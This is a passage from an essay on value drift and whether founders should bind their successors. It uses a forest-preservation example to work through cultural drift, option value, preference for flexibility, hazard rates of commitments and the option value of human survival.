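4. Nations have since absorbed the peasant cultures, and the world's elites increasingly share a single culture. Thanks to peace, health and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die.
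5. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for large changes in values, mostly without regard to whether they help a culture survive.
6. Values therefore no longer reliably track what a culture needs in order to survive.

Hanson calls this cultural drift. He thinks technology and business methods still improve quickly, because one firm can try a new machine and others can copy it if it works. But a couple can't easily try new norms of marriage or schooling when everyone around them follows the old ones.

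A toy model shows why weaker selection could matter. Suppose 5% of the cultures with a helpful custom slip into a harmful one each generation, and neighbours then replace half of the cultures that have harmful customs. The harmful share settles at about 5%. If neighbours replace only 1% of them, it settles at about 83%, even though customs go wrong at the same rate. The model leaves out cultures' ability to notice and correct their mistakes, which may be what modern societies do best.

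Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026), humanity is probably no longer having enough children to replace itself, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. He expects small religious groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to eventually take over. If the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America went on doubling every twenty years, they would number more than 6.5 billion after 280 years.

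Low fertility may not come from a change in values. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) describes research with Patrick Norrick that attributes the decline to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Hanson's own *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution* lists nine ways old habits may misfire in new conditions. For example, contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, and pensions mean they no longer need children to support them in old age. People could respond to both without valuing children any less.

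Hanson answers that a healthy process of cultural evolution would correct such misfires sooner. He suggests that a correction that once took about 50 years may now take 275. These figures should carry very little weight, because he based them only on the median of five AI chatbots' estimates of the slowdown.

In October 2026, Hanson warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. In another post that month, *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, he imagined giving a group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and factual knowledge. If they soon adopted modern values, that would suggest that modern people hold those values more because of their circumstances than because of moral insight.

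Some critics think Hanson misdiagnoses the problem. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that the cause is too much selection rather than too little. In this account, competition leads people to pursue measurable stand-ins for what they want, and makes culture, universities and cities increasingly alike. Tan and Hanson agree that societies are losing variety they may need, but more competition would help only if Hanson is right about the cause.

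Others doubt the forecast. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essayist who had interviewed Hanson is sympathetic to the theory but doubts that innovation would collapse if the population shrank. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, argue that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap AI as capable as humans would keep innovation going, but he doubted that it would arrive in time. Recent progress in AI makes that doubt much less plausible.

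The forecast about the Amish may also be wrong. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that a growing group may change, and that some of its members may split off and rediscover liberal values. Over 280 years, a small rise in the number who leave would make an enormous difference.

One question in the post is from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If liberal societies die out and the Amish replace them, selection is working just as Hanson says it should. He answered in the comments that people value things about their culture that its successors would discard. Romans who loved Rome had reason to prevent its fall, even though the Christian culture that followed was better at surviving. He added that the fall of a culture as widespread as today's would do damage almost everywhere.

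That is a sensible answer, but it makes survival a means to keeping what people value now. The interviewer also noticed a difficulty with it. People want to protect parts of their culture from natural selection, but Hanson's theory is that escaping natural selection put their culture in danger. They would have to give up some of their values to save others, and the theory provides no way to decide which ones deserve saving.

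Survival is also a poor standard of goodness. A society that conquered its neighbours and forced its women to bear ten children each might meet that standard very well. The founders' successors might even survive better after turning the forest into farmland. But no value can guide a society for long after everyone who holds it has died, so anyone who wants their values to last has to care about survival to some extent.

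### By how the change came about

The naturalists might have fewer complaints if their neighbours had changed their minds after a long, open debate than if a timber company had bought every newspaper and spent thirty years telling children that forests breed disease. They could object to the company's campaign without first deciding how much forests really matter.

How people came to change their values matters partly because it is evidence of whether the new values are better. Suppose that open debate wins people over to a better view 60% of the time and to a worse view 30% of the time, while propaganda wins them over 80% of the time in either case. An outsider initially thinks the new view is equally likely to be better or worse. If people adopt it through open debate, the chance that it is better rises to two in three. If they adopt it through propaganda, the chance stays at one in two.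 Their acceptance is then no evidence for the new view, though the view may still be right.

We still need to say what "better" means here. A realist will take it to mean closer to the truth, and an anti-realist may take it to mean closer to what people would accept on reflection. Some people also think manipulation wrongs its victims whatever they end up believing, an objection that doesn't depend on either meaning.

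Few people reason their way to their values independently, so approving only of those who do would be too demanding. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old couldn't say how anyone worked it out. Huemer argues that they still know it, because their society reached the figure by a reliable method, and he thinks a child who simply learns that slavery is wrong can know that in the same way. The naturalists should therefore ask how the country lost interest in forests, not how each citizen did.

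A forced change of values is not always a loss, because people may later have good reason to keep the new values. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that many countries gave up the slave trade under British pressure, and that Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. Conquerors have also used force to spread their religions.

A better test is what has kept the new values in place since the change. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for someone's power over them does not count if that power produced the acceptance. Japanese voters have had decades to hear the case against democracy and organise against it, and they have kept it. People who still support their rulers only because they never hear them criticised have had no such chance.

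The naturalists would also have to apply this standard to themselves. Many of them probably love forests because they grew up near one, or because a grandparent took them for walks. If such accidents discredit their neighbours' indifference, they also discredit the naturalists' love. The neighbours could reasonably ask whether the naturalists had ever seriously considered the case for cutting down the trees.

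### Four judgements on small families

Two hundred years ago, most people in what are now rich countries expected to have many children and thought this was right. Most now want one or two, or none. Costs and contraception explain some of this, but ideals also seem to have changed. Until the 1960s, Americans told pollsters that the ideal family had, on average, more than three children. By the late 1970s, the average was about two and a half. Suppose that at least part of the change is value drift, and that people now care less about large families for their own sake and more about personal freedom.

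By the values most people in those countries hold today, this is a gain, especially for women, who can have a career and don't have to spend twenty years pregnant or nursing. A great-grandmother who saw her nine children as the purpose of her life might think it a sad decline.

Realists will disagree among themselves. A total utilitarian may think that the loss of so many happy lives outweighs almost everything people have gained. Someone who shares Huemer's liberalism will probably approve, because women have become freer and more equal. The two could disagree even if they agreed on every fact about birth rates. Realism implies that they can't both be right, but it doesn't determine which of them is.

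Hanson considers the change a loss if it lasts, because a culture whose members don't replace themselves will eventually give way to one whose members do. Over a shorter period it might not be a loss, since parents with fewer children can spend more on educating each one, and the countries that first adopted small families became some of the richest and most powerful in the world. If fertility recovered to about two children per woman, their cultures could keep a preference for fairly small families indefinitely.

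The change came about differently in different countries. In much of Europe, couples had smaller families because they chose to, though they also copied their neighbours and worried about money. In China, the government limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until 2015, and officials enforced the limit with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. When the government relaxed the limit, births rose briefly and then fell further. Housing and schooling are expensive in Chinese cities, so the fall may have little to do with values. But many young adults there grew up without siblings and think of one child as normal, so they may now freely prefer the kind of family that the state forced on their parents.

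## What leaving a decision open is worth

The founders may never find out whether their successors' values will be better or worse than their own. They could leave the decision about the forest to people who will know more than they do, instead of settling it for good. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to work out what leaving a decision open is worth, often using examples much like the founders' forest.

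### Waiting for better information

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to put off an irreversible development. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restated the argument with a simple model of wild land that someone can develop now, later or never.

Suppose the founders compare their own lifetimes with the century that follows. Ecologists are studying the forest and will know by the start of that century whether it is exceptional, for example because many of its species live nowhere else. The founders put the chance that it is exceptional at 40%. The table shows the benefits in millions of crowns.

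| | Founders' lifetimes | Next century, if the forest is exceptional | Next century, if it is ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest stands | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Land is farmed | 25 | 50 | 50 |

If nobody were doing the research, the founders should fell the forest now, for a total of 25 + 50 = 75. If they kept it for their own lifetimes, their successors would still have to decide based on averages. A standing forest would be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 to them and farmland 50, so the successors would fell the forest, and the total would be only 10 + 50 = 60.

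The research will tell the successors whether the forest is exceptional. They will keep it if it is and fell it if it is not, so keeping it for now is worth 10 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 80. The founders should wait, even though farmland has the higher expected value in both periods given what they know today.

The option value is the gain from being able to learn while the forest still stands. If *K* is what keeping the forest will be worth next century and *F* is what farming will be worth, then

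option value = E[max(*K*, *F*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*F*])

where E means the average over what the ecologists might find. Here it is 70 − 50 = 20. It can never be negative, because people who learn the answer can always ignore it. Felling now is worth 75 with or without the research, since the findings would come too late. The prospect of learning can therefore only strengthen the case for keeping the forest. The argument doesn't require the founders to dislike risk.

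Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example concerns a wild perennial relative of maize from a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. They supposed that breeders might use it to grow maize more cheaply, but assumed only a one in four chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit. Although the later benefits averaged $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it, the option value was still $328 million, so developing the land is justified only if the immediate gain is larger than that.

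An option value is only one item in the calculation. If farming were worth 50 to the founders in their own lifetimes instead of 25, felling now would bring 100 and they should do it, even though the option value would still be 20. Economists also use "option value" for different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, given that people preserve the land, from the net value of preserving it when they can learn. For the founders, the first is 20 and the second is 80 − 75 = 5.

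The result also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the choice is all or nothing and that nobody learns anything from developing the land. If clearing a corner of the forest were the only way for the founders to find out how well the soil grows wheat, they would have a reason to clear that corner. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also points out that people gain nothing by waiting if the uncertainty can never be resolved.

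### Not knowing what people will want

The ecologists are studying facts, but the founders may be just as unsure about tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who first chooses a set of options and later picks one option from it. Kreps showed that people who like to have more options, in a certain consistent way, behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. To such a person, a set *A* is worth

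*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of having taste *s* when the time comes, *u*(*x*, *s*) is what option *x* is worth to someone with that taste, and "max" picks out the best option in *A*.

Suppose the founders' successors are equally likely to love wild places or to prefer farms. The founders could do three things with the forest.

| Option | Worth to lovers of wild places | Worth to lovers of farms |
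|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | 10 | 2 |
| Managed woodland | 7 | 6 |
| Farmland | 0 | 9 |

If the founders had to pick one option permanently, they should pick managed woodland, which is worth (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5 on average. Wilderness is worth 6 and farmland 4.5. But if they leave all three options open, lovers of wild places will choose wilderness and lovers of farms will choose farmland, so the set is worth (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5. Managed woodland, the best single choice, adds nothing to the value of the set because neither group would choose it.

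This is a strong case for an ordinary law, which the successors can repeal, because it leaves them the full set of options. Felling the forest now would leave them a set worth 4.5, and an unrepealable wilderness law would leave them one worth 6.

But Kreps's formula covers only one later choice, and successors who clear the forest will leave only farmland to the generation after them. Suppose they love farms, care about the third generation as much as themselves, and think its tastes are again a toss-up. Clearing the forest is worth 9 to them and leaves a set of options worth 4.5, for a total of 13.5. Managed woodland is worth 6 and, if it can grow wild again, leaves a set worth 9.5, for a total of 15.5. So even people who prefer farmland may have good reason not to clear the forest yet.

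### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on values

Carlo Ludovico Cordasco of the University of Manchester uses Kreps's idea to explain why people with different values might accept the same rules. Social contract theories try to justify institutions by showing that people would agree to them. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked people to imagine choosing a constitution without knowing what their social position would be. Cordasco objects that this reason for agreeing fades as people learn their position.

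He relies instead on people's uncertainty about their own future values, an uncertainty that lasts longer. A woman may know exactly how rich she will be and still not know what she will care about after having a child or changing her religion.

In Cordasco's example, Alf and Betty are booking a restaurant for tomorrow. Alf prefers meat and Betty prefers fish. If both were sure of their tastes, each would insist on a different restaurant. But suppose Betty thinks there is a 30% chance that she will want meat tomorrow, and that a fish restaurant would then leave her 20 units worse off. She should accept a restaurant that serves both as long as its higher prices or poorer cooking leave her less than 0.3 × 20 = 6 units worse off. Alf can reason in the same way.

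Cordasco applies this to disputes over building. People who want to protect a neighbourhood may one day need cheaper homes for their children, and people who want more homes may come to value quiet streets. Both groups could accept permission to build in stages, with time limits and review dates. A finished building is hard to undo, but a council can withdraw permission to build more. Similarly, the naturalists and the sawyers could agree on licences to fell a few hectares at a time, each lapsing unless the legislature renews it.

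People who are certain their values will never change have no such reason to compromise. Cordasco also counts only futures that people have a real way of reaching and could recognise as their own under values they already hold. He concedes that an agreement among the living may neglect options that matter only to people not yet born. That is a serious limitation for the founders, because a naturalist who is sure she will love the forest until she dies gains nothing for herself from a repealable law and needs some other reason to care about what later people will want.

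### Resources that people only use up

Even for someone who does care, uncertainty about later tastes is not always a reason to conserve. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, began with a resource such as oil, which is worth nothing to anyone until they use it. At some unknown date, people's tastes will change. With probability *q*, they will value any given use of the oil at 1 + *a* times what people do now. Otherwise, they will value it at 1 − *b* times as much. The expected multiplier is

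Γ = *q*(1 + *a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

Let *W*(*S*) be the most that people with today's tastes could get out of a remaining stock *S*. If later people value every use of the oil half as much again, every plan for using it becomes worth 1.5 times as much. The best plan is still the best, so the stock is worth 1.5 × *W*(*S*) to them. Before anyone knows which way tastes will go, the stock left at the date of the change is therefore worth

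*q*(1 + *a*)*W*(*S*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*W*(*S*) = Γ*W*(*S*)

If Γ is 1, this equals *W*(*S*), the stock's value if tastes were certain to stay the same. The present generation then faces the same problem as before, so it should use the same amount of oil.

Suppose two generations share 100 barrels of oil, and the value of using *c* barrels is √*c*. If the present generation gives its successors' values equal weight, it should choose *c* to maximize √*c* + Γ√(100 − *c*). At the maximum, one more barrel adds the same value in either generation, so 1/√*c* = Γ/√(100 − *c*), which gives *c* = 100 / (1 + Γ²). In the table, the successors will value oil either 50% more or 50% less than people do now.

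| Chance that they value it more | Expected multiplier | Barrels to use now | Barrels to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 61 | 39 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 39 | 61 |

Beltratti and colleagues conclude that saving more of a resource because later people may care more about it is justified only if we believe that they will care more on average.

This result is consistent with Kreps, because knowing the successors' tastes is useful only if it would change what somebody does. People who love farms would do different things with the forest than people who love wild places, but the successors in the oil example will burn whatever they inherit whether they value it a lot or a little, so keeping more oil for them has no option value. The result also assumes that the two generations' values share a common scale, which is as hard to justify here as it was when Pettigrew averaged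 the values of different selves.

### When the standing forest is valued

People value a standing forest as well as the timber they cut from it. Beltratti and colleagues therefore considered a second case, in which people get value *u*(*c*) from what they consume and *v*(*S*) from the stock that is left. Only *v* is uncertain. Later people will value the standing forest more or less than we do, but they will value timber the same.

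In this case people should generally keep some of the stock for ever. If tastes never changed and *δ* were the rate at which people discount the future, they should stop felling at the point where

*v*′(*S*) = *δu*′(0)

The left side is what one more standing tree is worth each year, and the right side is the yearly interest on what it would be worth as timber. If tastes may change, the best amount of forest to keep can be larger or smaller than the amount this equation gives. It is smaller if there is only a slight chance that later people will value the forest more.

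Uncertainty can now matter even when the expected multiplier is 1. In a simplified example with one hectare and two periods, the hectare is worth 11 in each period as farmland and 10 now as forest. If the forest were certain to be worth 10 later too, the founders should clear it at once and get 22, because waiting and then clearing it would bring only 21.

Now suppose the forest will be worth either 15 or 5 to the successors, with equal probability. The average is still 10. But the successors will keep the forest if it is worth 15 to them, and will clear it and get 11 if it is worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth 10 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 11 = 23, and the founders should leave the hectare alone.

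Successors who don't care for the forest can still use its land or timber, while successors who love it can't bring it back once it has been cleared. Beltratti and colleagues suspected that this alternative use of the forest would generally justify conserving more, but they couldn't prove it.

### Whose satisfaction counts

In all these calculations, an outcome is good if the successors themselves like it. The economist Horowitz, in *Preferences in the Future*, calls this attitude nonpaternalistic altruism. A nonpaternalistic altruist cares how well off later people are by their own standards, but not what makes them well off, while a paternalistic altruist wants them to have particular things. To help poor people today, the first would give them money and the second would subsidise their rent.

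Horowitz notes that economists commonly assume the nonpaternalistic kind, and that few have studied the paternalistic kind over time. Yet people who fear value drift usually have something like the paternalistic kind in mind. They would not be reassured to hear that their successors will be perfectly happy without the forest. "Paternalistic" is a slightly unfair word for the naturalists, who may simply want the forest to stand, without claiming to know what is good for anybody.

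The distinction can reverse the value of keeping options open. Suppose the founders love wild places and judge every outcome by their own tastes. Wilderness is worth 10 to them, managed woodland 7 and farmland 0. Their successors are still equally likely to love wild places or farms, and will choose accordingly.

| What the founders leave open | Worth by the successors' tastes | Worth by the founders' tastes |
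|---|---|---|
| All three options | 9.5 | 5 |
| Wilderness or managed woodland | 8 | 8.5 |
| Wilderness only | 6 | 10 |

Each time the founders remove an option, the set gets worse by their successors' tastes but better by their own. Kreps's formula can't represent the founders' view, because it assumes that a set of options is always at least as good as any smaller set taken from it. Parfit's young Russian would have rejected that assumption, since he signed the document to leave his older self fewer options.

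Horowitz also describes how values may change quite predictably. People tend to value the natural world as they know it and judge gains and losses against that. Hardly anyone alive today feels the loss of the passenger pigeon, which died out in 1914, but people would probably fight hard to save it if it were dying out now.

In Horowitz's numerical example, the environment may deteriorate, and a conservation policy would undo half the damage at a cost of 5% of one period's income. A policy-maker plans to wait and adopt the policy only if the environment gets worse. By today's standards, acting after a decline would score 5,225 and doing nothing 4,800. But by then people will be used to the poorer environment. By their standards, acting will score 5,985 and doing nothing 6,000, so they will do nothing.

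A policy-maker who doesn't foresee this will think that waiting scores 11,612.5 over the two periods and acting now only 11,450. One who does foresee it will realise that nobody is going to act later, so waiting scores 11,400 and it is better to act at once. Keeping the choice open is worth nothing by this policy-maker's standards because nobody is going to use it.

### A break-even rule for fallible founders

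Many people who fear drift think the forest ought to stand but admit that they could be wrong, either about a moral truth or about what they would want after careful reflection. They can then compare their own chance of being wrong with their successors'.

The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose the founders are 60% sure the forest should stand forever. They can settle the matter with a law that nobody will be able to repeal, or they can leave it to their successors, who will make one final decision. Either mistake, keeping a forest that should have been felled or felling one that should have been kept, counts as a loss of 100.

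If the founders bind their successors, they have a 40% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If they leave the matter open and the successors have a chance *e* of choosing wrongly, the expected loss is *e* × 100. The founders should therefore leave it open if *e* is below 40%, which requires only that the successors be less likely to choose wrongly than the founders are now.

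Value drift makes *e* larger, but by less than the founders might expect. Suppose that successors who still care about getting the answer right will have learned a good deal, and will be wrong only 20% of the time. Successors who have stopped caring will fell the forest whatever the arguments. They will be wrong whenever the founders are right, which is 60% of the time. If *d* is the chance that the successors have stopped caring, then

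*e* = 0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.6*d* = 0.2 + 0.4*d*

This reaches 40% when *d* is 50%. The founders should leave the matter open unless they think their successors are more likely than not to stop caring.

The answer is very different if the founders are 90% sure and successors who still care would be wrong only 5% of the time. Successors who had stopped caring would be wrong 90% of the time, and the break-even value of *e* would fall to 10%. The founders should then bind their successors if the chance of indifference is more than about 6%.

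But they should be careful about claiming to be 90% sure. The professors and doctors who campaigned for eugenics were also very confident. It would help to ask how often people this certain about a disputed moral question have turned out to be wrong, although we can only judge that by today's standards.

Founders who recognise no standard except their own present values can be wrong only about facts. If they are also sure of their facts, the break-even point is zero, and the rule never gives them a reason to leave a decision open.

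### When the break-even rule fails

Wrongly felling the forest and wrongly keeping it will rarely do equal harm. Suppose the first would cause a loss of 100 and the second a loss of only 20, and there is a 40% chance that keeping the forest is wrong. Binding the successors to keep it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the successors would be wrong 20% of the time whichever answer is right, leaving the decision to them has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 13.6. The founders should therefore bind them, even though the successors would make mistakes only half as often.

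If the two losses were swapped, the loss would be 40 from binding and 10.4 from leaving the matter open. That might be the right comparison if the law keeps people out of a forest where their families had lived for generations. If the law can't be repealed, a wrongful exclusion is as permanent as the felling of a forest, so the founders should count the harm to everyone the law would ever keep out.

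Leaving a matter open can also cause losses in itself. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and may mean missing the best moment altogether. If the naturalists have to fight off a repeal campaign after every election, at a total loss of 15, then with equal stakes *e* must be below 25% instead of 40%.

The successors may be no better informed than the founders. If they only repeat what their grandparents taught them, they will also be wrong 40% of the time, and leaving the choice to them gains nothing. The founders can make this less likely by paying for research, recording their own reasons and doubts, and protecting people who argue against the law.

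The founders may also doubt that any law can bind their successors. This doubt doesn't change the break-even point. Suppose the law has an even chance of holding, and the successors will decide for themselves if it doesn't. If *e* is 60%, passing the law reduces the expected loss from 60 to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50. Binding is still better than leaving the matter open, but it reduces the loss by only 10, whereas a law that was certain to hold would reduce it by 20. If the political effort of passing the law is equivalent to a loss of 15, the founders should leave the matter open.

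The rule also assumes that the successors decide only once, but under an ordinary law, every new legislature can decide again whether to fell the forest. Critics of option value add that in the worst futures, the people in power would be the least likely to use an open choice well.

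## When being reversible is a weakness

Each new legislature can repeal an ordinary forest law. The founders may have good reason to trust the next legislature, and perhaps the one after that, but people who want the timber need to win only one repeal vote to have the forest cut down.

### How small risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that the law has a 1% chance of being repealed each year (its hazard rate). Its chance of lasting *n* years without repeal is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for a century and 0.7% for five centuries. The founders could reasonably call the law safe in any given year, but it has a slightly less than even chance of lasting seventy years.

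Many commitments need several parties to keep them. If the forest lies across ten provinces and the naturalists want all of it protected, each of the ten legislatures must keep its own law. If each law has a 1% chance of being repealed each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is repealed in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The chance that all ten last a century is about 1 in 23,000. Legislatures do influence one another, though, and the five countries that left the landmine treaty within two months of each other were clearly not acting independently. If all ten provinces always repealed their laws in the same years, the chance of losing any of them in a given year would be only 1%.

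The odds are much better if one success is enough. With ten separate old forests, each under its own law, there is a 99% chance that at least one law will last a century. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) extends this idea to stored data. Someone keeps copies on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in any year, adds one extra drive each year, and replaces the failed ones as long as any copy is left. The data then has a 29% chance of lasting forever.

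Nobody can add an extra old forest every year, as one can with backup drives, and adding drives works only if they fail independently. Eubanks points out that even a tiny constant risk of losing every copy at once, such as from a comet strike, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. Value drift may well be a risk of this kind, because a public that stops caring about old forests will probably stop caring about all ten.

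### Whether the risk falls over time

No commitment with a constant hazard can last forever, however small the hazard is. A commitment has some chance of lasting forever only if its yearly hazards add up to a finite total and none reaches 100%. The table compares three hazard laws that all start at 1%.

| Hazard in year *n* | Lasts a century | Lasts five centuries | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
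| Always 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1/(*n* + 99) | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 1% × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ | 65% | 61% | 61% |

The second law's annual hazard halves in the first century and keeps falling, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. The third law's annual hazards are 1%, 0.98%, 0.96% and so on, which add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5. Its total risk over all time is roughly equal to fifty years at 1%, so its chance of lasting forever is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%.

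*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds the same condition for the survival of civilisation, where the hazard is the risk of a technological catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. It suggests that this risk could first rise and then fall, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Richer successors might likewise be more willing to go without the timber. But the people in the paper's model never stop wanting civilisation to survive, whereas the founders fear that their successors will stop wanting the forest. If that happens, greater wealth won't lower the hazard much.

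Uncertainty about the hazard should make the founders a little more hopeful. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the law's chance of lasting five centuries is about 30%, compared with 0.7% if the hazard were known to be 1%. Almost all of that 30% comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Founders who treated the average as certain would therefore underestimate the law's chances.

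### Lapses that people can repair

Free entry to a city museum is a very different case. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the city will start charging and, once it does, a 4% chance that it will stop. In the long run, entry is free for this share of the time:

restoration rate / (lapse rate + restoration rate) = 0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 80%

Free entry lasts a hundred years on average and each lapse lasts twenty-five, so entry is free 80% of the time. Values can drift back and forth for a thousand years without changing that share, as long as the rates of lapse and restoration stay the same. If values drift one way and nobody ever wants free entry back, the restoration rate falls to zero, and the share eventually falls to zero too.

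Even a repairable lapse can do permanent harm to the people who live through it. France restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848, but many of the people who lost their freedom in 1802 died before the second abolition. Before the founders call a lapse repairable, they should ask who would have to live through it until it was repaired.

### Felling and restoring

A forest law can lapse and return as easily as free entry to a museum, but the harm depends on how much loggers can cut in between. Suppose the law lapses and returns at the same rates as free entry, and loggers have some chance of destroying the forest in each year of a lapse.

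| Yearly chance of destruction during a lapse | Share of lapses that destroy the forest | Average time until the forest is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | about 100 years |
| 10% | 74% | about 150 years |
| 1% | 20% | about 600 years |

The law is equally easy to repeal in all three rows, but the forest lasts six times as long in the last row as in the first. If felling is slow, a later legislature has time to change its mind.

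The Tongass National Forest in Alaska shows how often this kind of protection can change. It is one of the largest temperate rainforests in the world, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. In 2001 the US government adopted the Roadless Rule, which restricted road building and logging in the undeveloped parts of national forests, including nearly half of the Tongass. The first Trump administration exempted the Tongass in 2020. The Biden administration then restored protection to 9.37 million acres, according to National Forest Advocates. In August 2026 the Department of Agriculture moved to rescind the rule nationwide, as reported in KTOO's *Federal government officially files to rescind the Roadless Rule* (2026).

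These reversals followed changes of president, so they are poor evidence that Americans' values have drifted, but the trees are at risk whether or not those values have changed. In NRDC's *Alaska’s Tongass National Forest at Risk Once Again*, an official of the campaign group warns that once a road cuts through such a forest, "we don't get their values back." That is a campaigner's phrase, and foresters can close a road and let it grow over, but restoring the rule would not bring back a five-hundred-year-old tree that had been cut down.

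A commitment's reversibility is a weakness when the commitment protects something from an irreversible act. One generation's indifference would be enough to cause a permanent loss, even if values fluctuated over time with no downward trend.

### One decision or many

Repeated decisions can reverse the break-even rule's answer. If a wrong outcome counts as a loss of 100, founders who were 60% sure the forest should stand would expect to lose 40 by binding their successors, but only 20 by leaving one final decision to successors with a 20% chance of error.

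Now suppose each generation decides afresh, with the same 20% chance of error, and that felling is final. If the forest ought to stand, the chance that five generations all keep it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it ought to be felled, one of the five will almost certainly fell it. The expected loss from leaving the decision open is therefore about 0.6 × 0.67 × 100 = 40, the same as from binding. Over ten generations it rises to about 54, so successors can do worse as a group than the founders even when each is half as likely to err.

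This overstates the danger in two ways. It treats a forest felled after two centuries as no better than one felled tomorrow, although several generations will have enjoyed the first. It also assumes that the generations make their mistakes independently. If they all reason alike, they will mostly reach the same judgment, right or wrong, and the expected loss will stay closer to 20.

### Whether survival keeps the choice open

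Philosophers have had a similar argument about human survival. The future might contain great happiness or great suffering, especially if people settle other planets and take animals with them, or create conscious machines. Someone who doubts that such a future would be good may wonder whether preventing human extinction is worthwhile. One answer is that survival has option value, because extinction is irreversible, whereas people who survive can learn more about ethics and the universe before deciding whether to settle space.

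*Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (Rozendal, 2019) traces this answer to Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if people continue to exist, they can always let themselves go extinct later or, more realistically, have a much smaller population.

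Rozendal objects that the option is useful only if later people are both able and motivated to change course. Such people would probably have avoided a terrible future anyway. We should worry most about futures in which people are powerful but unwise, or cannot coordinate.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, includes a numerical version of the same objection. They imagine being unsure whether, after full reflection, they would conclude that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness or take a more balanced view. They also imagine being unsure whether the future will belong to people who share those reflective values or to people who are indifferent to them. They give each possibility an even chance and use made-up values for settling space.

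| | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If the four combinations are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good successors who discovered that preventing suffering mattered most would stay on Earth, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option is therefore worth 2.5. If indifferent successors also refrained whenever settling space would be bad, the option would be worth 28.75. Over nine tenths of the possible benefit is lost because indifferent successors would settle space anyway.

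Brauner and Grosse-Holz also tried a fuller model, in which the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and estimated the option value at 0.07. The inputs are largely guesswork, so the figure mainly illustrates that a choice can be very important even when the option to make it later is worth little.

Even successors who wanted to stay on Earth might not manage it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that these successors would have to stop every group from leaving, perhaps against strong economic incentives. A decision not to settle space is thus a reversible commitment that many actors have to keep, and a breach may be irreversible. If ten independent groups could each launch ships and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one launch that year would again be 9.6%. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about preventing suffering on a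 vast scale, adds that civilisations separated by astronomical distances would find it very hard to coordinate.

More knowledge would not necessarily help either. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a dictator with a permanent hold on power, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Even if knowing what is good tends to make people want it, the dictator could avoid finding out. Founders who rely on their successors being better informed therefore risk that some will choose not to learn.

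### What each side concedes

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people in a dystopia are very unlikely to reflect carefully and agree to end it, because a society that could do so probably wouldn't have become so dystopian. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and says explicitly that it isn't arguing for making extinction more likely.

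None of the other critics discussed here concludes that people should seek extinction either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is probably good on most of the views they consider. They accept that survival has some option value on nearly every moral view, but their reasons for this conclusion have little to do with it. Work to reduce extinction risk also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate, and if humans died out, another civilisation with less sympathetic values might settle space instead.

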